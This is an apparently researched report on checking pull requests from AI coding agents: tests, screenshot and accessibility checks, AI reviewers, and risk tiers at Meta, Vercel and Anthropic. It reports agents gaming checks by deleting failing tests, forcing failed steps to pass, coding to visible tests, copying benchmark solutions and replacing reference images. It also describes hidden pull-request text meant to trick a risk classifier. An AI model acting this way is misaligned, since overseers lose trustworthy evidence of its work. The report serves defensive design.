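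False alarms are rare, although a build can fail because an outside download is unavailable. But neither check detects whether a valid program does the right thing. A form that charges 48 cents for a $48 order passes both checks, because 48 and 4,800 are whole numbers. GitHub's guide to agents' pull requests, summarised in @IT's *AIが書いたコード「問題なさそう」こそ本当は危ない GitHubが警告する“地雷”の正体* (2026), warns of code that builds and passes every test but is wrong. One of its examples is a missing permission check in a part of the program that no test reaches.

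A passing check also covers only the version of the shared code it ran on. If one pull request renames a function and another adds a call to it under the old name, each passes separately, but the program breaks once both have merged. To prevent this, the Claude Code team reruns every check against the latest shared code just before each merge.

### Tests, and who should write them

A test runs part of the program with a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one. It can catch wrong totals, missing error messages and damage to existing features, but only for inputs that someone thought to include, and only if the expected result is right.

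Some tests also fail for no good reason, for instance because a server answers slowly. Even a very low rate adds up. If a project has 1,000 tests and each wrongly fails once in 10,000 runs, independently of the others, the chance of at least one false alarm on a pull request is

1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.10

A team can have the platform rerun failed tests automatically. This removes most false alarms, but it also lets through real faults that appear only now and then.

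Tests are much weaker evidence if the agent that wrote the code also wrote the tests, because the expected results come from the same reading of the task. In the payment form, the agent assumed that the browser would send the total and the server would charge that amount. Its test would send $48, check for a charge of $48, and pass. Tests with a hundred other amounts would pass too, and a customer could still pay $1 for a $48 order. Such tests still show that the code does what the agent intended, and they reveal later changes that break it.

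The agent may also weaken the checks. According to @IT, GitHub's guide mentions examples such as deleting a failing test, skipping the style check, or adding a command that makes a failed step count as a pass.

The remedy is to have someone else write the tests from the acceptance criteria before the coding agent starts. The test writer can be a programmer or another agent that sees the criteria but not the code. The tests are stored where the coding agent's account can't read or change them, and the platform runs them on every pull request. For the criterion about the total, the agent's form would fail a test that creates a $48 order, sends a payment request with the total changed to $1, and checks that the charge is $48.

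Preventing an agent from changing the tests isn't enough, because an agent that can read them can write code that handles only the tested inputs. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* mentions a similar problem on a public benchmark, where some models copied solutions from the projects' histories instead of solving the tasks.

When tests are hidden, an agent that knows only that something failed may not be able to fix it. The platform could report which criterion failed without revealing the input. But the agent learns a little more about the tests from each failure, so it is worth limiting the number of attempts or saving a few tests for the final run.

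For a bug fix, GitHub's guide recommends asking for a test that fails on the old code and passes on the new. An agent that can't write one may have misunderstood the bug or fixed only part of it. Platforms can check this automatically by running the new test on both versions. Many of the tests in Qi and colleagues' study of performance fixes would have failed this check.

### How often published tests are wrong

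Even widely used tests written by people contain many errors. OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark that METR used, in August 2024 as a cleaned-up version of an earlier one. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 27.6% of the 500 problems, chosen from those that models often failed. At least 59.4% of the audited problems had tests that reject correct solutions. These roughly 82 problems make up at least 16% of the whole benchmark. The rate among the other problems is probably lower, because models usually pass their tests.

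OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing it. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. The forum post *SWE-bench Pro is even worse* reports a separate audit of the full set, which found that 15–24% of the tasks can't be solved as written. Some of these tasks have tests that require the exact class names (labels for parts of a program) used in the original solution, which an agent can only guess or remember from its training.

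These tests wrongly reject good code, but tests can also be too lenient, as METR's experiment with maintainers showed. The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed the tests half the time on tasks that take a person about 50 minutes. Maintainers accepted its code half the time only on tasks that take about 8 minutes, though they also rejected code for poor style.

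A company's own tests may well be no better, because fewer people examine them. A test that is too strict can waste time, and an agent that keeps working until everything passes may also change correct code to match the wrong test. The platform then merges the result. Before a test becomes a condition for merging, someone should compare it with its criterion and run it on both a version known to be right and one with a deliberate fault. Tests of a web page should use what a customer sees, such as the button labelled "Pay", rather than the names of functions inside the program.

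### Screenshot comparison

Screenshot comparison detects changes in appearance that nobody intended. It works as follows:

1. A designer compares the finished page with the design, in each state and at each screen size, and approves a screenshot of each as the reference image.
2. On every later pull request, a program opens the page in the same browser, with the same window size, fonts and sample data, and with animations off.
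3. The program takes a new screenshot and compares each pixel with the one in the same place in the reference image. A pixel counts as changed if its colour differs by more than a set tolerance.
4. The check fails if the share of changed pixels exceeds a threshold.
5. After a failure, a person looks at both images and either sends the change back or approves the new screenshot as the reference.

The design is usually a poor reference image because drawing programs and browsers draw the edges of letters slightly differently, so a strict comparison would report a change in almost every word.

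The threshold determines which errors the check misses. In a desktop screenshot of 1,296,000 pixels, a threshold of 0.1% allows 1,296 pixels to change, so the check passes even if 600 pixels of lettering on the Pay button are the wrong colour. With a threshold of 0.01%, which allows only 129, the check would catch the error, but it could also fail after a harmless browser update that redraws the edges of letters across the page.

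A better solution is to compare important parts of the page separately. If the Pay button measures 200 × 50 pixels, its lettering covers 6% of a picture that shows only the button, so a threshold of 1% catches the wrong colour. Small differences elsewhere on the page no longer count. To choose a threshold, a team can run the comparison 20 times on an unchanged page and set the threshold just above the largest difference. It can then plant a few small errors, such as a wrong border colour, and see whether the check catches them.

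False alarms are common because the check can't distinguish an intended change from a mistake. If the agent adds a field near the top of a form, everything below it moves down and thousands of pixels change. The check also misses anything without a reference image and nearly all behavioural errors.

A reference image made from the agent's own output can't show whether the page matches the design. Suppose the agent leaves out the security-code field, takes a screenshot and saves it as the reference. The comparison passes because the faulty page is being compared with itself, and fails only when someone adds the missing field. The same problem arises if the agent is allowed to replace the reference image after a failure. Reference images therefore need the same protection as the files that define the merge gate, which means a person approves every change. A designer can do this in about a minute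 per image without reading code.

It is still worth letting the agent compare its screenshots with the design while it works, as the Claude Code team does. According to @IT, Claude Code's creator, Boris Cherny, says that giving the agent ways to check its own work makes the final result two to three times better, though this is his personal estimate.

### Accessibility checks

An accessibility check compares the page's structure and colours with published rules that help people who have poor sight, use a screen reader or can't use a mouse. It catches form fields without labels, images without descriptions, and text that is too faint.

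It can also catch some colour errors that a screenshot comparison misses. The Web Content Accessibility Guidelines, the main international standard, set a minimum brightness ratio of 4.5 to 1 between ordinary text and its background. On a light grey button (#DDDDDD), near-black lettering (#0F1A20) has a ratio of about 13 to 1. The agent in the programmer's log used white lettering instead, which has a ratio of only 1.4 to 1 and fails regardless of how few pixels it covers.

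The check can confirm that a field has a label but not that the label makes sense, so a card-number field labelled "Field 3" passes. False alarms are uncommon for missing labels but more likely for text over a photograph, where the program may not be able to work out the background colour.

### Security scans

Help Net Security's *GitHub scans the code your pull request never touched* (2026) describes the security scans GitHub offers. CodeQL builds a model of the code and searches it for known dangerous patterns. For example, if the shop's search page inserts a customer's text directly into a database command, the customer could type a command and the database would run it. Another scan looks for passwords and access tokens left in the code, and a third compares newly added outside packages with a list of known vulnerabilities.

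A pattern search has trouble detecting violations of the shop's own rules. If the agent leaves out the check that only the customer who placed an order may open its payment page, nothing in the code looks unusual. GitHub therefore also offers an AI scan that examines what the code does to find flaws in its logic. Developers can also test such rules directly. Clinton says Anthropic does this for rules that must always hold, such as that one user can never read another's data.

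AI scans can raise many alarms that people then have to check. According to Help Net Security's *GitHub Copilot brings multiple AI reviewers to the same code change* (2026), the security company Forescout found 312 possible vulnerabilities in networking software through about 10 hours of automated analysis. Researchers confirmed 99 of them, about a third, after about 80 more hours of testing and review, or 15 minutes per candidate.

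It is unclear whether agents' code contains more such weaknesses than people's. According to Help Net Security, a study by New Relic, which sells monitoring software, found nearly twice as many critical faults in running AI-written code as in engineers' peer-reviewed code. But the peer review may explain the difference, and the faults weren't limited to security. Kraishan, however, found suspicious patterns less often in agents' pull requests than in people's.

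### How much AI reviewers find

An AI reviewer compares a change with its description, the rest of the repository and any requirements the reviewer has been given. It can notice faults that no one wrote a test or search pattern for. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* describes a routine-looking one-line change that would have broken a service's login system. The reviewer flagged it as critical, and the engineer said afterwards that they wouldn't have caught it.

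GitHub introduced *ReviewBench*, a benchmark for AI code reviewers, in October 2026 (Zhou and Carderera de Diego, *ReviewBench*, 2026; Help Net Security, *GitHub's ReviewBench puts AI code reviewers to the test*, 2026). It has 219 pull requests from 187 public repositories, with a smaller share of tiny changes than GitHub as a whole. To build a list of known issues, GitHub collected findings from human reviewers, later corrections to the code, analysis tools and AI models. It then merged duplicates and assessed each finding by the same rules. A reviewer's recall is the share of known issues it finds, and its precision is the share of its findings that are valid.

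The results depend heavily on which faults count:

| Faults to find | Reviewer | Share found |
|---|---|---|
| All known issues in ReviewBench | GitHub Copilot, Balanced tier, 1 October 2026 | 26% |
| Critical bugs in ReviewBench | Best set-up with one model | 61.3% |
| Critical bugs in ReviewBench | GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 together | 66.2% |
| Issues in real pull requests, as GitHub estimates them | GitHub Copilot, updated Balanced tier | 61% |
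| Bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai | Claude | About a third |

The 26% was the top result on the benchmark's ranking when Foma (2026) looked it up. Foma is an AI agent that publishes notes online, so the number deserves some caution. The 26% is low partly because it includes minor issues, and reviewers do better on critical bugs. The 61% for real pull requests may be too high. According to Help Net Security, GitHub measures recall on live changes by how much human review they still need, so a fault that people also overlook may not count as missed.

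Anthropic estimated the share at about a third by running its reviewer on old changes. Clinton gives the same share but credits "the automated processes we have now implemented", which could include more than one reviewer. Neither account gives the number of bugs or how many false alarms the reviewer would have raised on harmless changes.

In the earlier example, a new reviewer that caught a third of the errors other checks miss would lower *m* from 20% to about 13%. The expected harm from the script that deletes duplicate addresses would then fall from $1,020 to $680. A waiting period before deletions become final reduced that harm to $138, so limiting the damage can help more than adding a reviewer.

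Companies' benchmarks also tend to favour their own products. *Every AI code review vendor benchmarks itself, and wins*, by DeepSource, which competes in this market, reports that the review tool Greptile found 82% of bugs in its maker's test but only 45% when a rival, Augment Code, tested it on the same five repositories. GitHub's ReviewBench publishes its data so that others can repeat the test, but GitHub's own reviewer led the ranking that Foma saw. *Benchmarking and Studying the LLM-based Code Review* (Zeng, Shi and colleagues, 2025) provides an academic benchmark of 1,000 manually verified pull requests, but its results predate current models.

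### False alarms and cost

GitHub found that 75% of the comments from Copilot's Balanced tier pointed to real issues. Anthropic reported that engineers marked less than 1% of its reviewer's findings as incorrect, according to Help Net Security's *New Claude tool uses AI agents to find bugs in pull requests* (2026). The two figures aren't comparable, because an engineer can ignore a wrong comment without marking it.

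Both companies filter findings before anyone sees them. GitHub's Lite tier runs four reviewers and publishes a comment only if enough of them flag the same issue, so it can discard a real bug that only one reviewer found. The Balanced tier has another reviewer check each finding against other files. In one of GitHub's examples, a reviewer warned that an app would crash if a product was missing, but another file showed that the app handled missing products. Anthropic requires its reviewing agents to write a proof of each finding. Clinton says this raised confidence in the findings, and that the share of pull requests with substantive comments rose from 16% to 54%.

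False alarms matter more without human review. If every finding blocks the merge, the coding agent may change correct code in response to a false alarm. An agent allowed to dismiss findings could also dismiss correct ones. An organisation could let the agent act on the findings it accepts and send those it disputes to a person.

Help Net Security gives the median cost and estimated recall for each of Copilot's tiers: $0.19 and 57% for Lite, $1.18 and 61% for Balanced, and $7.90 and 67% for Max. The change that moved a button had an expected harm of $1, so Lite could save about 57 cents and is worth its price, while Max costs more than the expected harm. For the deletion script, even Max costs little compared with the expected harm. These comparisons assume that the reviewers catch each kind of error at their average rate.

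### Do reviewers share the author's blind spots?

The main objection to AI review is that a model may overlook the same mistakes in another agent's code that it would overlook in its own, because both may have learned from the same examples. Help Net Security's *GitHub Copilot CLI gets a second-opinion feature built on cross-model review* (2026) makes this argument about models that check their own work.

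One reply is to give each reviewer separate instructions. Anthropic uses several reviewers, each with a narrow task, and Clinton writes that they "do not share biases and blindspots", but he gives no data for this. Separate instructions keep a reviewer from skimming over security while it looks for slow code, and a reviewer that hasn't seen the author's reasoning is less likely to adopt it. But if the model lacks information about how a particular payment processor behaves, separate instructions won't help unless they include it.

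Repeating the review also catches somewhat more problems, because some misses are random. In GitHub's production test of the Lite tier, combining several independent runs of a model raised recall by 13.6% relative to a single reviewer.

Using a different model probably helps more, but the measured gain is modest. At a budget of $3 per review, the best set-up with one model missed 38.7% of the critical bugs in ReviewBench, and the two models together missed 33.8%. If two reviewers each missed 38.7% and their misses were unrelated, both would miss only

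0.387 × 0.387 ≈ 0.15

For the same money, the second model caught only about an eighth of the critical bugs that the best single-model set-up missed. The comparison isn't exact, because the two models had to share the budget, and some of the gain may be chance because the benchmark is small. ReviewBench may also understate how often models miss the same bugs, because its list of known issues leaves out any bug that every model and every person overlooked.

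GitHub's earlier experiment with a coding agent also found a gain. When a GPT-5.4 reviewer criticised Claude Sonnet's work, the pair closed 74.7% of the gap between Sonnet and the stronger Claude Opus on SWE-bench Pro. On long tasks involving at least three files, the pair scored 3.8% higher than Sonnet alone. In one case, the reviewer noticed that code in three files still read a stored value that the new code no longer wrote. But the experiment compared the pair with Sonnet alone, so part of the gain may come from having any second review. SWE-bench Pro is also the benchmark with about 30% broken tasks.

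Using a different model as the reviewer can't help much if the author and reviewer lack the same information. A reviewer that sees only the screenshot and the instruction to build a payment form is no more likely than the author to know what the page should do when the payment processor doesn't respond. The reviewer should therefore receive the acceptance criteria and report on each one separately. GitHub's *60 million Copilot code reviews and counting* says that Copilot's reviewer can flag code that looks reasonable by itself but doesn't match the project's requirements.

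### Checking the payment form

The build and type checks apply to the whole payment form. The other checks can cover most of its ten criteria if someone has compared each test with its criterion.

| Criterion | Automated check | Left for a person |
|---|---|---|
| Empty field | A test leaves out each detail in turn | Nothing |
| Loading | A test uses a slow simulated processor, and a screenshot comparison covers the page | Approve the reference image |
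| Declined card | A test has the simulated processor refuse the card, and a screenshot comparison covers the message | Approve the reference image |
| Double submission | A test sends two payment requests at once | Read how the server prevents a second charge |
| No answer from the processor | A test has the simulated processor stay silent | Confirm how the real processor behaves |
| Keyboard use | A test pays using only the Tab and Enter keys | Nothing |
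| Narrow screen | A test measures the page in a window 320 pixels wide | Approve the reference image |
| Who may see it | A test opens the page as another customer and without signing in | Nothing |
| Stored data | A test pays with a sample card and searches the database and logs for its details | Trace where else the card details go |
| Total charged | A test alters the total that the browser sends | Nothing |

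The designer can approve the images. Double submission, the missing answer and stored data need a programmer.

A bug that charges an order twice when it is submitted twice may appear only when the two requests arrive within a few milliseconds of each other. If one pair of requests in 1,000 triggers the bug, a test that sends 100 pairs has about a 90% chance of missing it. A programmer can instead check whether the database has a rule allowing only one charge per order.

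The test for a missing reply uses a simulated payment processor, which is based on assumptions about how the real one behaves. If the real processor sometimes takes the money and then fails to reply, a customer who tries again could pay twice, even though every test has passed. To check those assumptions, a programmer needs to read the processor's documentation or try its official test service.

The automated test searches for stored data only in the places it was written to check. The shop may also send error reports to an outside company, and a report about a failed payment could contain everything the customer typed, including the security code.

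## Deciding which changes a person must read

Some errors get past the automated checks, and few teams have time to read every change. An organisation therefore has to choose which changes a programmer will read. The choice depends on how likely a change is to contain an error the checks missed, how much harm that error would do, and how likely a reviewer would be to notice it.

### What a review is worth

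Suppose a company's agents produce 200 changes a week, 6% of them are faulty, and the automated checks catch a third of the faults. Of the 12 faulty changes, the number that get past the checks is

200 × 0.06 × 2/3 = 8

If a person reads all 200 changes and catches half of the 8 remaining faults, 4 are left. These rates are invented. At 15 minutes per change, the reading takes 50 hours a week, which is more than a full-time job. At the earlier rate of $60 for half an hour, it costs $6,000, or $1,500 for each fault caught. That expense is easier to justify if a typical fault loses a day's orders than if it misplaces an icon.

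Reading only some of the changes costs less per fault caught if those changes contain more than their share of the faults. Suppose 40 of the 200 changes affect payments, logins or stored data, and these contain 4 of the 8 faults. Reading those 40 takes 10 hours and catches 2 of their faults, at a cost of $600 each. Reading the other 160 also catches 2, but at $2,400 each, and those faults probably do less harm.

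The same reasoning works for a single change. A 2% chance of a $10,000 fault costs $200 on average. A review that catches half of such faults saves $100 on average, so it is worth up to 50 minutes of a programmer's time. The earlier change that moved a button had an expected harm of $1, so reviewing it is worth up to 50 cents, or 15 seconds.

A change with a 1 in 50,000 chance of causing a $10 million loss costs $200 on average, but a small company might not survive losing $10 million. It therefore makes sense to base the review requirement on the worst plausible loss as well as the average loss.

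### How Meta's RADAR selects changes

Meta's RADAR (Risk Aware Diff Auto Review) system reviews some changes and merges them without a person. Adams, Banga and colleagues (2026), who work at Meta, describe the system and report its results in *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta*, using the company's own figures. Over a year, the number of changes per developer rose by 51% and the typical change roughly doubled in length, while the share that people reviewed within a day fell.

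RADAR first identifies where a change came from. Some come from codemods, programs that make the same kind of edit in many places. If a codemod follows fixed rules, people can approve it once, and its changes then skip the AI review. If it uses a language model, its output can vary, so each change goes through the later checks. Other changes come from RACER, Meta's agent for routine maintenance. RACER works from runbooks, which are prepared instructions for one type of task, such as removing unused code.

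Over the previous 60 days, each runbook's changes must have caused no production incidents and had few reverts and few rejections by people. Enough of them must also have merged for the record to be meaningful. Two runbooks that make identical edits can therefore get different treatment. Meta permanently blocks some runbooks that have caused incidents. It also excludes any with "test" in the name, so that no agent can alter the testing system without a person reading the change.

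Next, a statistical model estimates how likely each change is to do harm, mainly by causing an incident, and ranks the changes by risk. Changes from runbooks on an approved list qualify if they rank in the safest 50%, while changes from other AI sources must rank in the safest 20%. Parts of the company can set their own thresholds, and one has effectively switched this step off for automated changes. Fixed rules also exclude open-source code, code covered by US financial-reporting law, and anything that already requires an extra review.

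A language model then reads the change and sorts each part of it into safe and risky categories:

| Safe | Risky |
|---|---|
| Restructuring code without changing what it does | Substantial structural changes |
| Removing unused code | Code that would take a lot of effort to review |
| Adding tests, log messages or protective checks | Bugs or errors in logic |
| Formatting, comments, documentation and tidier imports | Code that may run slowly |
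| Updating static files, such as images | Security weaknesses |

A person must read the whole change if any part of it is risky. Otherwise, the change can skip human review only if every part is in a safe category and the model rates its own confidence at 8 out of 10 or higher. But Adams and colleagues also write that a change in function can pass if the model judges it correct and low-risk, so the boundary may be less strict than the categories suggest.

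Meta also limits how many changes each runbook can merge in a day, from 10 for some up to 2,000 for those with an established record. This helps because one runbook's errors tend to share a cause. If a model update made 5% of a runbook's changes faulty and nobody noticed for a day, probably no more than one faulty change would merge under a limit of 10, compared with about 100 under a limit of 2,000.

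Finally, an approved change waits for a set time before it merges, and a person can reject it during that time. Nobody is required to review these changes, though, so most presumably merge unread.

Changes that people submit under their own names, which may include code an agent wrote, follow a separate route. By default, the author can merge only the safest 5% of these changes immediately and have a colleague read them later. A stricter second check can remove the need for that later review.

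### Why RADAR's changes cause fewer incidents

RADAR has reviewed 535,290 changes and merged 331,720 of them, or 62%. According to Adams and colleagues, the changes it reviewed have a third of the revert rate and a fiftieth of the incident rate of other changes. They publish only these ratios, not the rates.

Selecting low-risk changes could produce ratios like these even if RADAR's reviewer never caught an error. Adams and colleagues illustrate the risk score with an example in which flagging 10% of changes catches 60% of those that cause incidents. Suppose 100,000 changes cause 100 incidents. The 10,000 flagged changes cause 60 of them, a rate of 0.6%. The other 90,000 cause 40, a rate of about 0.04%, which is less than a thirteenth of the flagged changes' rate before anyone has reviewed either group. If the safest half of the changes caused only 2 of the 100 incidents, its rate would be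 1/49 of the other half's.

Adams and colleagues concede that this isn't a causal estimate. Meta didn't assign changes to RADAR at random, so the two groups may differ in ways nobody measured. They add that programmers may fix a fault without recording an incident, and that it can be hard to tell which of several recent changes caused an incident.

The ratios also count every change RADAR reviewed, including the 38% it didn't merge. If none of those were merged another way, and every change in the comparison group was merged, RADAR's revert rate per merged change would be about 54% of the comparison group's rather than a third.

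Other results in the paper are hard to interpret too. Meta relaxed one risk threshold from the safest 25% to the safest 50%, and Adams and colleagues say that safety remained stable. But they give only the overall ratios, without separate rates for before and after. They also report that the median time to close a change fell by "over 330%". A duration can't fall by more than 100%, so this probably means that changes reviewed by people took several times as long.

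Experts examined all the incidents in the paper and apparently judged that a human reviewer would have caught none of them, although the footnote on this is ambiguous. If that is right, human review would have prevented few incidents among these changes.

All this evidence concerns maintenance. A new screen built from a design mostly falls outside the safe categories, because it adds behaviour and often changes the structure of the code. The shop's address form would also store customers' data. A one-off screen doesn't come from a runbook with a 60-day record of similar changes. A replaced icon might qualify, but RADAR's results provide very little evidence on whether the form could be merged safely without human review.

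### Vercel's trial

A trial at Vercel, a web-hosting company, is closer to design work. According to Vercel's *58% of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review*, the repository contains the company's marketing site, documentation, sign-up pages and dashboards, and receives more than 400 pull requests a week. Before the trial, pull requests waited 29 hours on average, and people approved more than half without a comment.

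Vercel uses Google's Gemini, a language model, to label each change as high or low risk. Changes to logins, payments, security, infrastructure or data integrity are high-risk. Low-risk changes include interface work, styling, tests, documentation and features that are switched off. The model has to quote the relevant lines before it gives a label, and it labels a change low-risk if it finds no evidence of risk.

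Some decisions don't depend on the model. A change to 100 or more files always counts as high-risk, and changes to files with designated owners always need a person's approval. First-time contributors never get automatic approval. If the model fails or returns anything other than one of the two labels, the change goes to a person.

The company introduced the system in three phases. In the first, the model only labelled changes while the team spent about three weeks adjusting its instructions. In the second, it posted each label with the reasons for it, and engineers could report mistakes. In the third, the system approved low-risk changes automatically, although authors could still ask for a review.

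Vercel counted no reverts among 671 low-risk changes merged without review and 2 among 513 low-risk changes that were reviewed. It correctly concludes that skipping review made no measurable difference, but with only two reverts, the trial couldn't have detected a modest one. If review had no effect, both reverts would still fall in the reviewed group about 19% of the time.

A bigger problem is that each change's author decided whether to have it reviewed. Authors may well have asked for reviews of the changes they were least sure about and merged the easier ones unread. Vercel could have avoided this by picking low-risk changes at random for review.

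The model marked 92% of security changes and 93% of data-integrity changes as high-risk. If 25 of a week's 400 changes involve security, it would mislabel about two of them. The rule about designated owners may still send those two to a person, if someone has listed the right files.

Still, the trial sped up review of the changes people do read. The wait for a first review of large, high-risk changes fell from 24.7 hours to 9.0. Assembled's *Code review bottlenecks* reports a similar benefit at a company that makes customer-support software. After the company began approving low-risk changes automatically, it merged 3.5 times as many large changes, which its automatic reviewer generally didn't approve. But the baseline is from before the company used agents, so the agents probably account for much of the increase.

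### Anthropic's tiers and Claude Ship

*How the Claude Code team does code review* (Wang, 2026), a post written with Addy Osmani and Morgan Westlee Lunt, describes a classifier that assigns each change to one of three tiers, which require approval from no one, one person or two people. @IT lists examples for each tier: documentation, wording, internal features and additions behind a switch need no approval; ordinary product changes and changes to sensitive parts such as the automatic updater need one person; and the riskiest code needs two. A second classifier can flag a change for human review even when its tier doesn't require it.

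The team wants most pull requests to involve no more than one person, who can be the author, without increasing reverts or incidents. Wang points out that if either rises, the team has only moved people's time from reviewing code to repairing it.

In November 2026, Anthropic began selling a similar arrangement called Claude Ship. Help Net Security's *Claude Ship gives AI a seat on both sides of code review* (2026) describes its three agents. Code Review looks for faults, PR Steward fixes them and resolves failed checks, and Claude Approvals decides whether the change needs a person. When Anthropic introduced Code Review, it said the tool wouldn't approve pull requests because "that's still a human call". Claude Approvals can now approve them if the customer's policy allows it. If the customer also turns on GitHub's automatic merging, a change can go from pull request to merged code without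 human involvement, as The Tech Portal notes.

The customer's team writes the policy in plain language and stores it as a file in the repository. That file is part of the merge gate, so it needs the same protection as the other files that define the gate.

Anthropic's *ai in the pr review loop* warns that GitHub can count a bot's approval towards the required number. If a team requires one approval and assumes a person will give it, an agent may give it instead. Anthropic recommends requiring approval from code owners, the people designated as responsible for particular files.

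There are no published results for Claude Approvals on its own. Anthropic says that from June to September its Claude Code team more than doubled the number of pull requests it merged, while the share reverted fell by more than 40%. But ITPro's *Anthropic's new Claude Ship service hands the reins to agents* quotes the company as saying that Claude's review is "one layer of a broader process" on that team. The number of reverts may have risen even though the share fell, since the team merged more than twice as many pull requests.

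The arrangements differ most in who decides which changes are risky. The companies themselves reported all the results below, and The Tech Portal notes that nobody has independently checked Anthropic's.

| System | Who sets the tiers | What always goes to a person | What the company measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| RADAR | Meta, with thresholds that parts of the company can adjust | Code under financial-reporting law, open-source code, blocked runbooks | Revert and incident rates relative to other changes |
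| Vercel | The engineering team and the head of compliance | High-risk changes, files with owners, changes to 100 or more files | Reverts among low-risk changes with and without review |
| Claude Code team | The team and the owners of the code | The two higher tiers and certain files | Merges and share reverted over four months |
| Claude Ship | Each customer, in a policy file | Whatever the policy specifies | Nothing separate from the Claude Code team's figures |

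A team can also consult outsiders when deciding which changes a person must read. *We don't require human review on most PRs anymore* describes a company that worked out its policy with its auditors before letting an AI reviewer approve low-risk changes.

### Tiers for design work

Meta's system asks mainly what kind of edit a change makes, and Vercel's asks mainly which part of the product it affects. Design work needs both questions. A new page of opening hours adds a lot of code but can't do much harm, while a one-line edit to the login page could lock every customer out. The shop could use tiers like these:

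| Tier | Design changes | What a person does before the merge |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Corrections to ordinary text, replacement icons | Nothing |
| 2 | Colours, spacing and layout on one existing page | A designer approves the new screenshots |
| 3 | A new page that only displays information, with its switch off | A designer approves the screenshots, and a programmer reads the code before anyone turns the switch on |
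| 4 | A form that stores data, or a button or style that many pages share | A programmer reads the code |
| 5 | Payment, login and account-recovery screens, permissions, deletions, and the files that define these tiers | Two people read the code, including the owner of that part |

Changes in the first three tiers are unsupervised because nobody reads the code before the merge. Approving a screenshot doesn't count as reading the code. In tier 3, a programmer reads the code after the merge but before customers can see the page. Changes in every tier still go through the automated checks.

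Some small changes belong in a higher tier than they seem to. Changing "per year" to "per month" beside a price only corrects text, but it could lose the shop a lot of money. One line of styling can hide the button that lets a customer refuse marketing e-mails. A person should therefore review changes to prices, legal terms and consent notices, though not necessarily a programmer. Anthropic's *Running an AI-native engineering org* gives legal review as a case where the team still wants a human expert.

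The tier should depend on the files the agent changed, not on the request. If a designer asks for a darker Pay button and the agent also edits the code that sends the payment, the change belongs in tier 5. A change with parts in different tiers goes in the highest of those tiers. Simple rules about files can handle the clearest cases, and a language model can sort the rest.

An attacker could also target that model by hiding text in a pull request that tells it to label the change low-risk. Vercel removes invisible characters from the model's input, and the model can only return a label. Vercel says the worst a successful attack could do is get one low-risk change approved automatically. That seems too optimistic, because an attacker would want the low-risk label for a dangerous change. Rules about files are better protection here because no wording in the pull request can alter them.

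When the classifier is unsure, a team can decide by comparing the cost of a review with its expected value. Reading a change for 15 minutes costs $30. If reading a truly high-risk change is worth $100, as in the earlier calculation, a person should read any change with more than a 30% chance of being high-risk. If a fault would cost $100,000 instead of $10,000, reading a high-risk change is worth $1,000 and the threshold falls to 3%.

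A change that keeps failing review should also go to a person, whatever its tier. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) mentions a pull request that was reviewed more than fifty times overnight. @IT explains that about 59% of the places the reviewer flagged had been in the code since the first round, so the reviewer was mostly finding old problems a few at a time. A limit of five rounds would have stopped the repeated reviews much earlier.

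### Starting in observe-only mode

Vercel and Anthropic both advise starting in observe-only mode, where the system records which changes it would have approved but people still review everything. The team then counts how many of those changes contained a real fault.

The team needs to decide beforehand what counts as a fault, such as a missed acceptance criterion but not a preference for another name in the code. Hiding the labels from reviewers also helps, because someone who knows a change is "low-risk" may read it less carefully. The team can test the classifier separately by running it on 100 old changes to payment and login code and counting how many it labels low-risk.

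A short clean run proves little. If 1% of the would-be approvals are faulty, the chance of seeing no faults in 300 of them is

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

Finding no faults in 300 changes shows only that the fault rate is probably below 1%, with 95% confidence. For any run without faults, the upper limit on the rate is 3 divided by the number of changes, so showing a rate below 0.1% takes about 3,000 changes. This rule gives a limit of about 0.45% for Vercel's 671 changes, while Vercel's own, more cautious formula gives 0.6%.

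If 120 of the company's 200 weekly changes are low-risk, it reaches 300 of them in two and a half weeks and 3,000 in about six months. That assumes the reviewers notice every fault. If they notice only half, 300 clean changes show only that the fault rate is below 2%, and the company needs twice as many changes for the same confidence.

How long a clean run needs to be depends on what a fault costs. Suppose again that reading a change costs $30 and catches half of the faults. Skipping the review saves money if the fault rate is below the level in the middle column:

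| Cost of one fault | Review isn't worth $30 if the fault rate is below | Changes without a fault needed to show this |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 6% | 50 |
| $10,000 | 0.6% | 500 |
| $100,000 | 0.06% | 5,000 |

A team can easily collect 50 error-free text corrections, but it will probably never collect 5,000 error-free changes to a payment page. Its track record alone therefore can't show that payment page changes are safe to merge without human review.

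### Auditing a sample and withdrawing permission

If nobody reads the changes that the system approves automatically, the team will learn about faults in them only from customers and alarms. To keep measuring how often they contain faults, the team can have a person read a random 10% of them as carefully as any other change. At 120 automatic approvals a week, that means 12 changes and about three hours of reading. The platform should pick the sample after the agent has finished, so that the agent can't treat those changes differently.

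Anthropic's sample is weighted towards riskier changes, as Clinton explains. Reviewers find more faults for the same effort this way, but the share of faulty changes in the sample will be higher than the share overall. A team that wants the overall rate has to correct for the weighting or draw a second, unweighted random sample.

If the platform holds the randomly chosen changes until someone has read them, the team also gets the fair comparison that Vercel's trial lacked. Because the reviewed changes are picked at random, any large difference in later faults between them and the unreviewed changes probably comes from the review.

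The team should decide in advance which results will end automatic approval. One of Vercel's limits was a revert rate of 5.1%, three times its normal rate for all changes. That limit would have allowed 34 reverts among the 671 unreviewed changes, and it is 13 times the revert rate Vercel found for low-risk changes that people had reviewed. The 1% safety threshold Vercel also mentions for the unreviewed changes is much more useful.

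A simple rule is to withdraw permission to merge without review after two faults in 100 audited changes. This rule would withdraw permission about 9% of the time if the true fault rate is 0.5%, and about 91% of the time if it is 4%. A single fault should be enough if it involves money, customers' data or access to accounts.

It is better to withdraw permission from one source of changes than from all of them. At Meta, one incident within 60 days returns a runbook's changes to human review, while other runbooks' changes continue to merge without it. The platform should withdraw permission automatically, since a busy team may put off the decision. According to @IT, the Claude Code team doesn't yet have a mechanism that tightens approval when reverts or incidents rise, and its engineers want one before they let more changes merge without human review.

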